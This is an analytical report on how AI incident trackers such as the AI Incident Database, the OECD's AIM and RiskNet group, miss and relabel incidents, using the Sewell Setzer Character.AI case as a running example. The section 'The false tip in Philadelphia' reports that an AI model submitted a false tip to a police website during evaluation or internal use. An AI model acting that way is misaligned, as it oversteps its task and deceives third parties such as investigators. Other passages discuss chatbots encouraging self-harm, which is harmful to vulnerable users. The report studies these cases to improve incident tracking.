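A tracker's total depends on how it groups reports, even if every record meets its definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 826* concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide after reportedly becoming dependent on a Character.AI chatbot. Editors have attached 38 reports to it, covering his death, his mother's lawsuit and a settlement. A tracker that counts harmful events should count one incident, one that counts news events might count three, and one that does no grouping would count 38.

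### One death in two trackers

Setzer died on 28 February 2024. His mother sued Character.AI and Google on 22 October, a judge let the case proceed in May 2025, and the companies disclosed a settlement on 7 January 2026.

Atherton and McGregor tell AIID's editors to add news of a lawsuit or an official response to the record of the incident that prompted it. The editors therefore kept one record, dated it to the day Setzer died, and added a timeline from his first use of Character.AI to the settlement. They filed The New York Times' *Google and Character.AI to Settle Lawsuit Over Teenager's Death* (2026) under Incident 826 almost two years after he died.

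AIM's software collects further articles for only four days after an event first appears. The OECD chose this window to capture the peak of media coverage, but a lawsuit often comes months after the harm. Once the window closes, the only protection against duplicates is the check that compares each new event with the ten closest summaries already in AIM.

That check often failed in Setzer's case. The OECD's monitor has at least four records of his death:

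- *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (2024), from 6 November 2024
- *14-Year-Old's Suicide Linked to Character.AI Chatbot* (2024), from 4 December 2024
- *AI Chatbot Incident Spurs Calls for App Store Accountability* (2025), from 1 May 2025
- *AI Chatbot Conversations Linked to Teen Suicide in the US* (2025), from 8 October 2025

A fifth record, the OECD's *AI Chatbot Encourages Suicide, Prompting Parental Outcry Over Online Safety* (2026), probably describes him too, though its summary names nobody. AIM may well have more records of his death, since none of these dates from October 2024, when the lawsuit was reported worldwide. On a chart of AIM's records, one death in February 2024 looks like several deaths between November 2024 and March 2026.

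The record from 1 May 2025 shows that articles can join a record after the four days. It began with an opinion piece about app stores, and three weeks later more than 30 articles joined it, nearly all about the judge's ruling. AIM's models write a title and summary only once, when a record first appears, so the coverage of the ruling is filed under a title about app stores. This may also cause further duplicates, because the software compares the next story about Setzer with a summary that is partly about app store rules.

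The December record groups six Spanish-language articles, mostly about the dangers of AI companions. One has a headline translated from the Washington Post's "AI friendships claim to cure loneliness. Some are ending in suicide." AIID's editors attached the Washington Post article to an existing incident, Incident 826, while the other tracker made what seems to be the same article part of a new incident.

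AIID's count is correct, but its history of the case is incomplete. None of the 38 reports covers the May 2025 ruling, and the editor's timeline omits it. One report is mainly about a different child, a girl whose mother found her chat logs.

### How RiskNet groups reports

Zhang and colleagues had 264,776 event-level reports to group. Checking every pair would have taken about 35 billion comparisons, so their software first retrieves likely matches. It searches twice for each report, once by its full text and once by a list of extracted details, such as the people involved, the AI system, the cause and the result. The second search leaves out background material that has little to do with the incident.

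Each search returns the 150 most similar reports, which gives at most 300 candidates per report and about 79 million comparisons in total. The team considered 150 a generous limit because incidents in their training data rarely had more than 40 or 50 reports. But RiskNet's largest cluster contains 151 reports, which equals one report plus 150 candidates. This may be a coincidence, or the limit may have split some of the biggest stories.

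Next, a model estimates the probability that two reports describe the same incident. One part of the model checks whether labels such as the type of harm agree, and how similar the two reports' descriptions of the cause, outcome and so on are. The other part is a small neural network that looks for subtler patterns in the same descriptions. If the two parts produce scores *a* and *b*, then:

probability of a match = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b))

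The RiskNet team trained its grouping model on reports that the editors of AIID and AIAAIC had already grouped by incident. For every pair of reports about the same incident, the training data included three pairs of similar reports about different incidents. RiskNet's automated grouping therefore depends on earlier human curation.

Finally, the software builds the clusters. A report can join a cluster only if the model matches it with every report already there. Three reports show why this matters:

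- Report A is about the lawsuit over Setzer's death.
- Report B is about the January 2026 settlement. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, wrote that it covered multiple lawsuits.
- Report C is about another family's lawsuit over a different teenager.

The model could reasonably match A with B and B with C, since B concerns both families. If the software accepted chains of matches, it would combine the two tragedies into one incident containing all three reports. Under RiskNet's rule, A and C stay apart because they don't match each other, and B joins only one of them. This is better but still not right, because B belongs to both incidents. RiskNet assigns every report to exactly one incident, whereas AIID's editors can attach a report to several.

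In early experiments with chained matching, Zhang and colleagues got a single cluster of more than 260,000 reports. If they used the same 264,776 reports, that cluster held 98% of them, leaving fewer than 4,800 for all the other incidents.

A few mistakes per report are enough to cause this. Suppose the links between reports were random, with an average of *c* links per report. The share *S* of reports in the largest cluster would then satisfy:

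S = 1 − e^(−cS)

With four links per report, S is 0.98. A report with 300 candidates would have four false links if the model wrongly linked it to just over 1% of them. Real links are not random, but the calculation shows why a chained method needs an extremely accurate model.

### 476 clusters for 351 incidents

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on reports from AIID and AIAAIC, using the editors' groupings as the correct answers. The model judged 244,489 pairs of reports, with a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.82. Those figures imply roughly these counts:

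| | Same incident | Different incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model matches | 7,600 | 7,400 | 15,000 |
| Model does not match | 1,600 | 227,900 | 229,500 |
| Total | 9,200 | 235,300 | 244,500 |

Almost half of the matches the team accepted were wrong. One reason is that fewer than 4% of the pairs were true matches, and the rest were chosen because they looked similar. Another is that the team accepted a pair even if the model gave it only a 20% probability of being a match.

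Such a low threshold makes sense when a new report must match every report in a cluster, because a single missed match can keep it out. If the model recognises 82% of true matches and its mistakes are independent, a new report will match all five reports in an existing cluster only 37% of the time (0.82^5). A higher threshold would split even more incidents across separate clusters.

The finished clusters nevertheless scored 0.895 out of 1. To calculate this score, the team paired each true incident with at most one of the software's clusters, choosing the pairs that gave the best overall result. Each pair then received an F1 score:

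F1 = 2 × reports in both / (reports in the true incident + reports in the cluster)

The final score is the average over all true incidents. It can be high despite the poor pairwise precision because most false matches never affect a cluster. A report that wrongly matches one member of a five-report cluster stays out unless it also matches the other four. Large incidents also have much less influence on this score than on the pairwise figures. An incident with 20 reports contains 190 pairs and one with two reports contains only one, but each incident counts once in the average.

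The score also penalizes splitting only lightly. Suppose the software divides a ten-report incident into clusters of eight and two. The larger cluster scores 2 × 8 / (10 + 8), or 0.89, and the score ignores the smaller one. If this happened to every incident, the score would still be 0.89, even though the tracker would contain twice as many incidents as it should.

In the test, the software produced 476 clusters for 351 true incidents, which is 36% too many. If the same ratio applied to all of RiskNet, its 54,386 clusters would represent about 40,000 events. The real ratio could be quite different, because the full collection contains many more similar events and at least half of its reports come from a Chinese supplier that was not part of the test. The 36% also understates the number of mistakes, because each wrong merge lowers the total and offsets a wrong split elsewhere.

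### Suggesting the right incident to an editor

An editor who receives a new report must decide whether the database already has the event. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (July 2025), Russo, Orlando and colleagues tested software that ranks AIID's existing incidents by their similarity to a report. They used an October 2024 copy of the database, with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. They trained the software on three quarters of the data and tested it on 475 reports.

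They compared several methods. BM25, a standard search formula, scores texts by the words they share. A second version used a language model to add likely search queries to the text. Cross-encoders process a report and an incident together and score the pair. Sentence-embedding models process the two separately and compare the results by cosine similarity, as AIM does.

| Method | Correct incident in top 3 | Correct incident in top 10 |
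|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 58% | 67% |
| BM25 with added queries | 70% | 79% |
| Better of two cross-encoders | 67% | 84% |
| Best sentence-embedding model | 98% | 99% |

The best model was small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. Its other scores imply that, given the full text, it ranked the correct incident first for about 95% of reports. With titles alone, the correct incident was in the top three only 77% of the time.

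These results probably overstate how well the software would work for AIID. Every test report belonged to an incident that was already on the list, but the first report of each of the 815 incidents, about one report in five, must have matched no existing incident. The software always returns a ranking, and Russo and colleagues did not test whether a low similarity score reliably indicates a new event. The training data probably also included other reports about many of the test incidents, which makes them easier to recognise than a recent event.

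In another experiment, Russo and colleagues added training reports in chronological order. Top-three accuracy started at 92% with 571 reports, dipped to 88%, then rose to 95% with 2,855. They have not yet tried the software in the editors' workflow.

Even so, three good suggestions would save an editor a lot of searching, and the editor could still reject all three. The study also suggests that finding likely matches is the easier part. AIM's duplicates may come more from the model that makes the final decision, or from summaries that omit what two stories have in common.

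### One record with many harms

Trackers also make the opposite error, merging separate events into one record. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Implicated in Violent Attacks and Suicide in North America* (2026) combines a school shooting in Canada, allegedly planned using ChatGPT, with the suicide of an American man who had used Google's Gemini. The OECD's *Parents Testify to Congress After Teen Suicides Linked to AI Chatbots* (2025) covers the deaths of two teenagers, one of whom was probably Setzer. If so, AIM has both split his death across several records and merged it with another teenager's.

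Composite records, which summarise a pattern or combine several cases, can dominate a count of harms. For example, two composites account for almost all of the 10,014 or more cases that Mengesha and colleagues estimated from AIID's 2025 incidents about chatbots and self-harm. One is based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide. Neither number can be compared with a count of deaths.

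Setzer also appears in a composite entry in the AI Incident Database about chatbots that posed as therapists, which draws on the alleged victims of Incidents 826 and 863. Atherton and McGregor allow this kind of overlap for coordinated campaigns. A campaign and one of its events can each have a record if both are useful to someone searching the database, and editors should link the two. An analyst who adds up harms has to leave out one of the records to avoid counting the same harm twice.

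Most of the apparent increase in AIM's records about chatbots and self-harm came from composites and duplicates. Mengesha and colleagues found 8 records for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed composites and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, too few to reveal much about a trend. AIID had only 12 records for 2025, but they included six individual cases, twice as many as AIM's 77 records. The two searches were not identical, and AIID's six cases include suicidal thoughts as well as acts, but a tracker with more records does not necessarily have better coverage.

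### Missed merges and wrong merges

Allmendinger and colleagues instructed their model to keep records apart when in doubt, because a wrong merge erases an incident. This is the right choice for anyone who looks up individual cases. A duplicate wastes a few minutes of a reader's time, but a reader can't notice a case that has disappeared into another record. Someone has to reread and re-sort all the reports to undo a wrong merge. A merged record can also link a company to a harm that involved only its competitor's product.

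Missed merges may distort incident counts more than wrong merges do. Suppose a tracker covers 100 events. Its software creates five records for each of ten famous cases, which adds 40 records, and wrongly merges ten obscure cases into five records, which removes five. The total is 135 records, and nearly all of the error comes from the missed merges.

Some kinds of harm also produce more duplicate records than others. Setzer's death led to a lawsuit, a court ruling and calls for new laws, and each brought more articles that could start a new record. A death that a local newspaper covered once will have one record at most. Duplicates therefore inflate the count of harms that reach courts and parliaments, and an analyst can't correct for this by reducing every category by the same percentage.

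A tracker can avoid some of this trade-off by linking records that may describe the same event instead of merging them. Readers would still find both records, and analysts could count each linked group once. AIID's editors already link related incidents, but those links don't mark possible duplicates. AIM's software could add a label for possible duplicates whenever its model's result is uncertain.

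### A test set for grouping

Nobody can yet say which method groups reports best. Zhang and colleagues and Russo and colleagues tested different tasks with different measures, and the OECD's description of AIM gives no results for its grouping step. A fair comparison would give every method the same reports in the order of publication. The test set should include:

- all the available reports on about 200 events over at least two years, so that lawsuits, rulings and settlements are covered
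- similar but separate events, such as two deaths that involved the same chatbot
- the first report on each event, for which the correct answer is a new record
- articles that belong to several incidents, and trend stories that belong to none
- coverage of the same event in several languages

As in an audit of false positives, two people would need to work independently, settle their differences and publish how often they had disagreed.

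Scoring should show splits and wrong merges separately. One suitable measure, B-cubed, calculates precision and recall for each report, then averages them. Precision is the share of reports in the same record that concern the same event, and recall is the share of the event's reports that are in that record. If software splits a ten-report incident into clusters of eight and two, precision is perfect, but average recall is only 0.68 ((8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) / 10). The low recall shows the split much more clearly than an F1 score of 0.89.

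Two hundred events would be enough to detect frequent splitting, but not to measure rare wrong merges precisely. If 4 of 200 records combined separate events, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 5%. The test would therefore need extra groups of similar events, scored separately.

AIID's existing groupings would be an easy starting point for testing software that groups reports, since editors have already sorted thousands of them. But a test that used those groupings as the correct answers couldn't show whether the software groups reports better than the editors do.

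## Which harms never reach a tracker

An auditor can find false positives and duplicates by checking a tracker's records, but a harm that never became a record leaves nothing to check. Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a tracker as a funnel with six stages, and an incident has to pass all of them. Automated collection and human editors can help at only some of these stages:

| Stage | What has to happen | Automated collection | Human editors |
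|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | No help | No help |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI contributed | No help | Little help, because a source has to establish AI's role |
| Recording | Someone writes the harm down, and the record survives | Little help | Can preserve the text of published articles |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | No help | Little help |
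| Capture | The tracker picks up the report | Main strength | Slow, and depends on what people read |
| Scope | The report fits the tracker's definition | Fast, with more mistakes | Main strength |

A harm must survive all six stages to reach the tracker, so the survival rates multiply. If half of the harms that enter each stage survive it, only 1.6% reach the tracker (0.5^6). Perfect software and perfect editors would raise the last two survival rates to 100%. The tracker would then have four times as many records, but it would still miss almost 94% of all harms.

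### Harms that nobody publishes

Conversations with chatbots are private, so most of the harm in them is hard to detect. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 2.4 million conversations with American users seeking support in 2024, and 4 million in 2025. The estimate relies on OpenAI's figures for how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning and how often its models respond well, and it assumes that other companies' chatbots are similar. It could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But AIID had only 12 matching incidents for 2025, so nearly all of these conversations would be missing even if the estimate were 100 times too high. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that harms this private or widespread should be measured with surveys and data from AI companies instead of individual incident reports.

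Companies may also miss harms caused by the AI systems they run or host. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that many companies monitor these systems but might not see the later effects of an agent's actions.

Some harms are never attributed to AI because the people who know about them don't know AI was involved. A person arrested after a false facial recognition match may never learn that software suggested their name. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two such wrongful arrests a year from 2022 to 2024. Seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 facial recognition searches by April 2023. State and local police conduct most searches, but nobody has systematically counted theirs. These numbers don't give an error rate, but Mengesha and colleagues think the documented arrests are probably a significant undercount.

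Many investment scams never come to a journalist's attention. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, of which about 4,400 mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. If that rate still holds, the 4,400 complaints represent about 92,000 victims. AIID had 21 incidents of deepfake investment scams that year. Some of these cover many victims, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The FBI's annual report gives only totals, so neither software nor editors can turn the individual complaints into records.

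Some harms leave no usable record. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern. AIID keeps the full text of articles in case a newspaper later deletes them, but this doesn't help with harms that nobody documented.

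Lack of disclosure also keeps harms out of trackers. AIID's guide limits the database to "publicly documented allegations", and AI companies rarely document their own failures in public. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7%) in their filings. The study did not count blog posts or press statements, so the share they disclosed publicly is probably higher. *From Incidents to Insights* used a broader measure, official public responses from the developer or deployer. AIID began tagging these in 2023, and only 5.8% of new incidents had one by March 2025.

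Trackers therefore depend mostly on victims, journalists, researchers and courts, who can take a long time to make a harm public. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the date a database gave for the incident was a median of 117 days after the harm began. For a quarter of these incidents, the gap was at least 485 days. Software that checks the news every day probably can't shorten this delay much, because a lot of it passes before the first article appears.

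### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The public learned of it only in October, when Anthropic disclosed it in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

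No news scraper could have found this case earlier, because no news outlet had covered it. The police had received the tip, but it was marked as spam, and they presumably had no reason to suspect that an AI model had written it. Anthropic could have connected the tip to its model but took about two months to notice. The case was therefore delayed at attribution for the police and at detection for Anthropic. After Anthropic disclosed it, journalists wrote about it, and either kind of tracker could have picked it up.

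The case could still fail at the last stage because the tip was treated as spam and so may not have misled any investigator. AIID's editors might call it a near harm if they see the spam check as an outside intervention, while it would probably be a hazard under the OECD's definition.

The case also shows a problem with comparing companies. A company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will appear in trackers more often than one that does neither, even if their models behave equally badly.

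### Crash reports and news reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where outsiders can compare news-based records with mandatory reports. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes. They must report a crash involving an automated driving system if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash had certain consequences, such as a death, a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, an inflated airbag, or specified property damage.

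In this data, Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes that met their criteria in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Most involved property damage rather than injury. They did not count the crashes in AIID or AIM because the official data made doing so unnecessary, and nobody else appears to have published such a count.

AIID grew from 962 incidents on 10 March 2025 to 1,460 in spring 2026, a gain of about 500 incidents of all kinds. Even if every new incident had been one of the 1,021 self-driving crashes from 2025, AIID would have added only about half of those crashes.

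The real share is probably far lower. In May 2024, Agarwal and Nene found that Tesla or the robotaxi company Cruise was the deployer in about 8% of AIID's incidents. If 8% of the 500 new incidents were crashes, AIID would have gained about 40 crashes, or 4% of the official count of 1,021. This is only a rough guess, because many Tesla incidents involve driver assistance, which the official count excludes, and the 8% leaves out other robotaxi companies.

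For AIM, even a rough limit is difficult to calculate. The OECD doesn't offer a bulk download, but its website exports up to 100 results at a time, so a researcher could assemble a list of crashes in batches and compare it with NHTSA's.

Some of the missing crashes don't belong in a tracker. If a human driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the operator may have to report the crash to NHTSA, but AIID's but-for test would probably exclude it. NHTSA's data can also contain several reports about one crash, because more than one company may report it or a company may file an update.

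Mandatory reports are still much better than news reports for measuring trends. Mengesha and colleagues divided the crash counts by estimates of the miles self-driving vehicles drove, about 57 million in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of crashes almost doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. A count based on news would also have depended on how much robotaxis interested journalists.

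### Countries, languages and newspapers

In May 2024, 424 of AIAAIC's 905 incidents, or 47%, concerned the United States alone. The United Kingdom had 59, China 53, India 21 and Canada 18. India has about four times as many people as the United States but had a twentieth as many incidents in AIAAIC.

Some of this difference is real, since American companies make many of the most widely used AI systems and Americans adopted them early. The rest probably comes from where the evidence is published. The eight news websites that supplied the most reports to AIID at the time were all in English:

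| News website | Reports in AIID, May 2024 |
|---|---|
| The Guardian | 143 |
| The Verge | 95 |
| The New York Times | 94 |
| The Washington Post | 71 |
| Wired | 69 |
| Vice | 54 |
| Reuters | 53 |
| BBC | 53 |

Newer figures for countries and news websites are hard to find, but in 2026 Allmendinger and colleagues still warned that the databases overrepresent large companies from the English-speaking world. Some of AIID's contributors now use language models and Google Translate to cover other languages, which helps if they know where to look. A small group of people submits most of the reports, so coverage depends heavily on which languages they search.

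AIM probably covers more languages than the four in its website's filter. One of its records of Sewell Setzer's death groups articles in Spanish. Allmendinger and colleagues' dataset also includes an incident about Meta's advertising systems, which relies on articles in Greek and apparently came from AIM.

RiskNet is skewed differently, because about two thirds of its event-level reports are in Chinese and nearly all the rest are in English. A scam covered only by Portuguese-language newspapers would probably be missing from RiskNet but could appear in AIM, while a faulty delivery robot covered only by Chinese newspapers is much more likely to be in RiskNet. Using both would improve coverage, but an analyst couldn't simply add their totals, because the two trackers overlap and count incidents differently.

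Comparisons between countries need similar care, because if AIM lists more American incidents and RiskNet lists more Chinese ones, the difference would mostly reflect where each system gets its news.

Monitoring more languages helps only at the capture stage. In a country where few journalists write about AI, or where victims can't safely criticise the government, software that reads every newspaper will still find very little. Mengesha and colleagues expect trackers to favour sudden, dramatic harms to vocal English-speaking victims, especially in regulated industries and fashionable areas of technology. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States has a good chance of inclusion, a discrimination case that reaches court has a moderate chance, and slow harm to a marginalised group has a low chance.

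### What RiskNet's 96% recall leaves out

Zhang and colleagues tested RiskNet's keyword filter on 9,561 articles from AIID and AIAAIC. The filter classified 9,138 of them as related to AI, a recall of 96%, so it rarely discards the kind of article those databases already contain.

Testing a keyword filter on articles that people submitted reveals little about the articles nobody submitted. People submitted the test articles because they noticed that AI was involved, and a keyword filter will usually catch an article that makes this obvious to a reader. Because the filter checks only an article's main keywords, both the filter and the people who submit articles could miss a long story about a wrongful arrest that mentions facial recognition once, near the end.

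Suppose newspapers publish 10,000 articles about harms that involve AI. In 6,000 of them the AI is obvious, and the other 4,000 mention only a "computer error" or a "new system". If AIID and AIAAIC contain only articles of the first kind, testing the filter against them will give a recall of 96%. But if the filter misses all 4,000 of the others, its true recall is 58% (0.96 × 0.6).

Later steps lose more reports, since RiskNet's recall for specific events was only 76%. If errors at the two steps are independent, about 73% of event reports with obvious AI involvement would pass both (0.96 × 0.76).

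A better test would start from harms found without searching the news for AI. Researchers could take a random sample of court judgments or ombudsman decisions about automated systems, find any newspaper coverage of those cases, and check how much of it the filter keeps.

### Estimating what two trackers both missed

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, and checking how many of the next catch already have a mark. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many incidents are missing from two trackers:

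estimated total = (incidents in tracker A × incidents in tracker B) / incidents in both

If tracker B contains half of tracker A's incidents, it presumably contains half of all incidents, so the total is about twice the size of B. This estimate holds only if appearing in one tracker doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other.

Allmendinger and colleagues' merged dataset provides most of the numbers. It has 2,872 incidents from the human-curated databases, AIID and AIAAIC, and another 6,129 that came only from AIM. They don't report how many of the 2,872 were also in AIM, and the answer makes a large difference:

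| Human-curated incidents also in AIM (assumed) | All AIM incidents | Estimated total | Missing from all three trackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7,129 | 20,500 | 11,500 |
| 2,000 | 8,129 | 11,700 | 2,700 |

Even with the real overlap, the formula would not give a good estimate of all AI harm, because the trackers share many sources. Mengesha and colleagues think AIID and AIM probably draw on much of the same material. Suppose 10,000 incidents occur and 2,000 of them reach the news. Each of two trackers records a random half of those 2,000, so each has 1,000 and they share 500. The formula gives 2,000 (1,000 × 1,000 / 500), which is the number that reached the news. It leaves out the other 8,000, which had no chance of appearing in either tracker.

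The estimate falls further if both trackers tend to find the same stories. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 news incidents are famous, and each tracker finds 80% of those but only 20% of the obscure ones. Each tracker still has 1,000 incidents, but they now share 680 (640 famous and 40 obscure). The estimated total drops to about 1,470, which is below even the 2,000 incidents in the news.

Poor matching, by contrast, raises the estimate. If an analyst fails to match 100 of the 500 shared incidents in the first example, the estimate rises from 2,000 to 2,500. Duplicates and false positives in AIM also inflate it. A plausible total could therefore result from several large errors that cancel out.

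Researchers who study migrant deaths face similar problems. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that the International Organization for Migration recorded 53% to 72% of fatal incidents and 62% to 81% of deaths. The share of deaths is higher because incidents that kill many people are more likely to be recorded. The study's model allows for causes that affect several sources at once, such as the weather or the severity of an incident, but some dependence between sources may remain. It also warns that the overlap between sources will look too small if the organisation notes only the first few for each incident. AI trackers could have the same problem, because an editor who has enough evidence for an incident may not look for more sources.

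No statistical correction helps if one list contains the other. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) describes an abandoned plan to estimate missing accidents by comparing its aviation accident database with two global lists. The database had already imported both lists, so the overlap would only have shown how well the import worked. Using RiskNet with AIID or AIAAIC for capture-recapture would have the same problem, because RiskNet has imported both.

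Researchers could measure a tracker's coverage better with a list of incidents that doesn't depend on the news. For example, they could draw 200 random crashes from NHTSA's data, remove those that don't meet the tracker's definition, and search the tracker for the rest. If all 200 met the definition and the tracker contained 10, its coverage would be 5%, with a plausible range of roughly 2.5% to 9%. This would directly measure coverage of one type of harm, though not of harms from scams or chatbots.

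### The case for mandatory reporting

A legal duty to report could reveal harms that a company knows about but has no reason to publish. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu et al., 2026) identifies the lack of robust monitoring and reporting as the most notable gap in how governments and companies deal with AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues, citing Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), argue that AI lacks the institutions for consistent reporting that made aviation and nuclear power safer.

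Official investigations can also explain why something went wrong. *From Incidents to Insights* describes Macrae's 2022 study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae could identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones, partly because regulators had published detailed investigations. Most AIID incidents have no such reports to supply the technical details that news articles leave out. Companies were supposed to provide these details voluntarily, but the 5.8% response rate suggests that most won't respond unless they have to.

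*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that regulators don't have to predict every harm in advance, because reports can alert them to new ones. It also argues that reporting is relatively cheap, because a company pays only when something goes wrong and regulators can ask for less paperwork about minor incidents. A reporting system still costs money to set up and maintain, and regulators could receive more reports than they can read. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes that AI agents themselves could file reports, and recommends filters to prevent a flood of spurious ones.

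*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring companies to disclose severe incidents, much as they already disclose serious cyberattacks to the SEC. Companies could report other incidents voluntarily to an anonymised government database modelled on one that NASA runs for aviation. The paper also calls for insurers to build a shared database that includes private information from their customers. This could cover harms that a company settles quietly, although outsiders might not be able to see the data.

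Existing laws are much narrower. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide or use high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report to the EU's AI Office, but businesses that use those models don't have the same duty. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

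California's law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 require only a few AI developers to report incidents, and they cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Claude's false tip might not have qualified under either law, unless a regulator had treated it as a loss of control. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction had a law specifically requiring companies to report AI incidents.

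Even with a reporting duty, companies can't report harms they haven't noticed, and the duty also affects which events they investigate. Mengesha and colleagues found a possible example in data on cyberattacks against large financial firms. Confirmed data breaches made up 87% of the recorded incidents in one year and 96% in the next. The firms probably handled attacks internally when no data was exposed, because those attacks didn't trigger the same disclosure duties. An AI reporting law that covers only severe harm could similarly leave out most near misses, which AIID tries to collect.

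The biggest limitation for trackers is secrecy. The EU's authorities have no duty to combine the reports they receive or share them with the public, and the laws in California and New York don't require publication either. A regulator can use a confidential report to investigate one company, but other companies can't learn from it. Publication can also pressure companies to improve. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries in American mines fell after mine operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

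Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details private, such as an unfixed security flaw or a victim's medical history. Regulators could withhold these and still publish the date, type of system and kind of harm for each report. That would give researchers a second list that doesn't come from newspapers, with enough detail to show which harms the news misses.

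## How definitions and labels shift over time

An analyst who charts several years of incidents assumes that each label kept the same meaning throughout. Taxonomy drift is a change over time in what a tracker's categories mean, or in how people or software apply them. It has three main causes:

- The definition changes. Until November 2024, the definition of an incident behind AIM included "deviations from expected performance", even without any harm.
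- The labeller changes. In the same month, the OECD replaced AIM's older software with language models from OpenAI.
- The world produces cases that the categories did not foresee. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy asks which technical failure caused an incident, but as Paeth and colleagues point out, deepfakes can do harm without any technical failure. A tool that makes a convincing fake video of a politician has worked as intended.

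Any of these can move a line on a chart even if AI harms exactly as many people as before.

### AIM's two changes in November 2024

AIM's older software looked for incidents one sentence at a time. According to the OECD's archived note, it picked out pairs of names, such as "Tesla" and "Autopilot", and estimated the probability that the sentence described an AI incident involving both. It used RoBERTa, a much smaller model than today's, which its developers trained on 766 examples of incidents and 996 similar examples that were not incidents. A second model then labelled the severity, the type of harm and the people affected using only that sentence and the next two, so a later statement that nobody was hurt could not affect the labels.

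In the developers' test, the second model chose the right severity for 76% of examples but the right type of harm for only 57%. Today's software works from three full articles, so its labels are probably better, but the OECD hasn't published comparable figures for it.

The older definition of an incident was broader in some ways. A translation app that made comical mistakes could count because it did not perform as expected. The older definition of AI was also broad enough to include a simple statistical credit score. But the older incident definition covered only "unexpected or unintended" events, which on a strict reading excludes a criminal's deliberate use of a cloned voice. Today's definition clearly includes harmful use.

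The structure of the labels has also changed. Hazards used to be the lowest severity level and are now a separate class. The older software gave each incident exactly one type of harm, but a record can now have several, so the count for a type can rise for that reason alone.

AIM's share of hazards rose from 25% in August 2024, when Ledford searched it, to 37% in spring 2026. The OECD changed both the definition and the software between those dates, so the increase can't show whether journalists wrote more warnings. The older software had also chosen the wrong severity for about a quarter of its test examples.

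The OECD could separate the effect of the changed definition from that of the new models by running today's software on the same month of news twice, once with each definition. Any difference beyond random variation would come from the definition. Running the older software on that month as well would show the effect of the new models.

### An unfinished relabelling

Relabelling AIM's older records with the newer method should make the years easier to compare, but the OECD has not announced that the work is finished. On 2 December 2026, more than two years after the switch, the OECD still stated on its methodology page that older records were "currently being" relabelled. Much of the work has probably been done, since AIM held about 5,000 fewer records in spring 2026 than expected from its earlier size and growth, but the page doesn't specify which records still need relabelling.

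A partly relabelled series can be badly misleading. Suppose AIM adds 1,000 records a year, of which 100 involve psychological harm. The old model recognises 60% of these and wrongly gives the same label to 10% of the other 900, so the chart shows 150. The new model recognises 90% and mislabels only 3% of the rest. In the year of the switch, the true number rises to 130, and the chart shows 143. All these figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the older records:

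| Older records relabelled | Earlier year | Later year | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 143 | −5% |
| Half | 134 | 143 | +7% |
| All | 117 | 143 | +22% |

The true change is +30%. Without relabelling, a better model turns a large increase into a small decrease.

Even complete relabelling leaves older events more heavily filtered than newer ones. The OECD describes relabelling the incidents and hazards that AIM had already collected, not searching the old news again. An event from 2022 therefore has to pass both the old filter and the new one, while an event from 2026 has to pass only the new one. If each filter independently keeps 90% of real incidents, AIM will contain 81% of the older ones and 90% of the newer ones, so incidents will appear to have grown by 11% even if the real number stayed the same.

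AIM will probably have to change models again, because OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. If the OECD uses the replacement only for new events, AIM's charts could have another break in early 2027.

### New tags and old entries in AIID

AIID's counts can also change without any new incidents. Its editors tag each entry with the companies, people and kinds of AI system involved. Atherton and McGregor expanded the list of preferred tags in Version 2 of their guide, with more terms for AI agents, coding assistants and synthetic media. Even when a company calls its product an "agent", an entry gets the tag "AI agent systems" only if there is evidence that the system carried out several consequential steps, such as changing accounts or deleting files.

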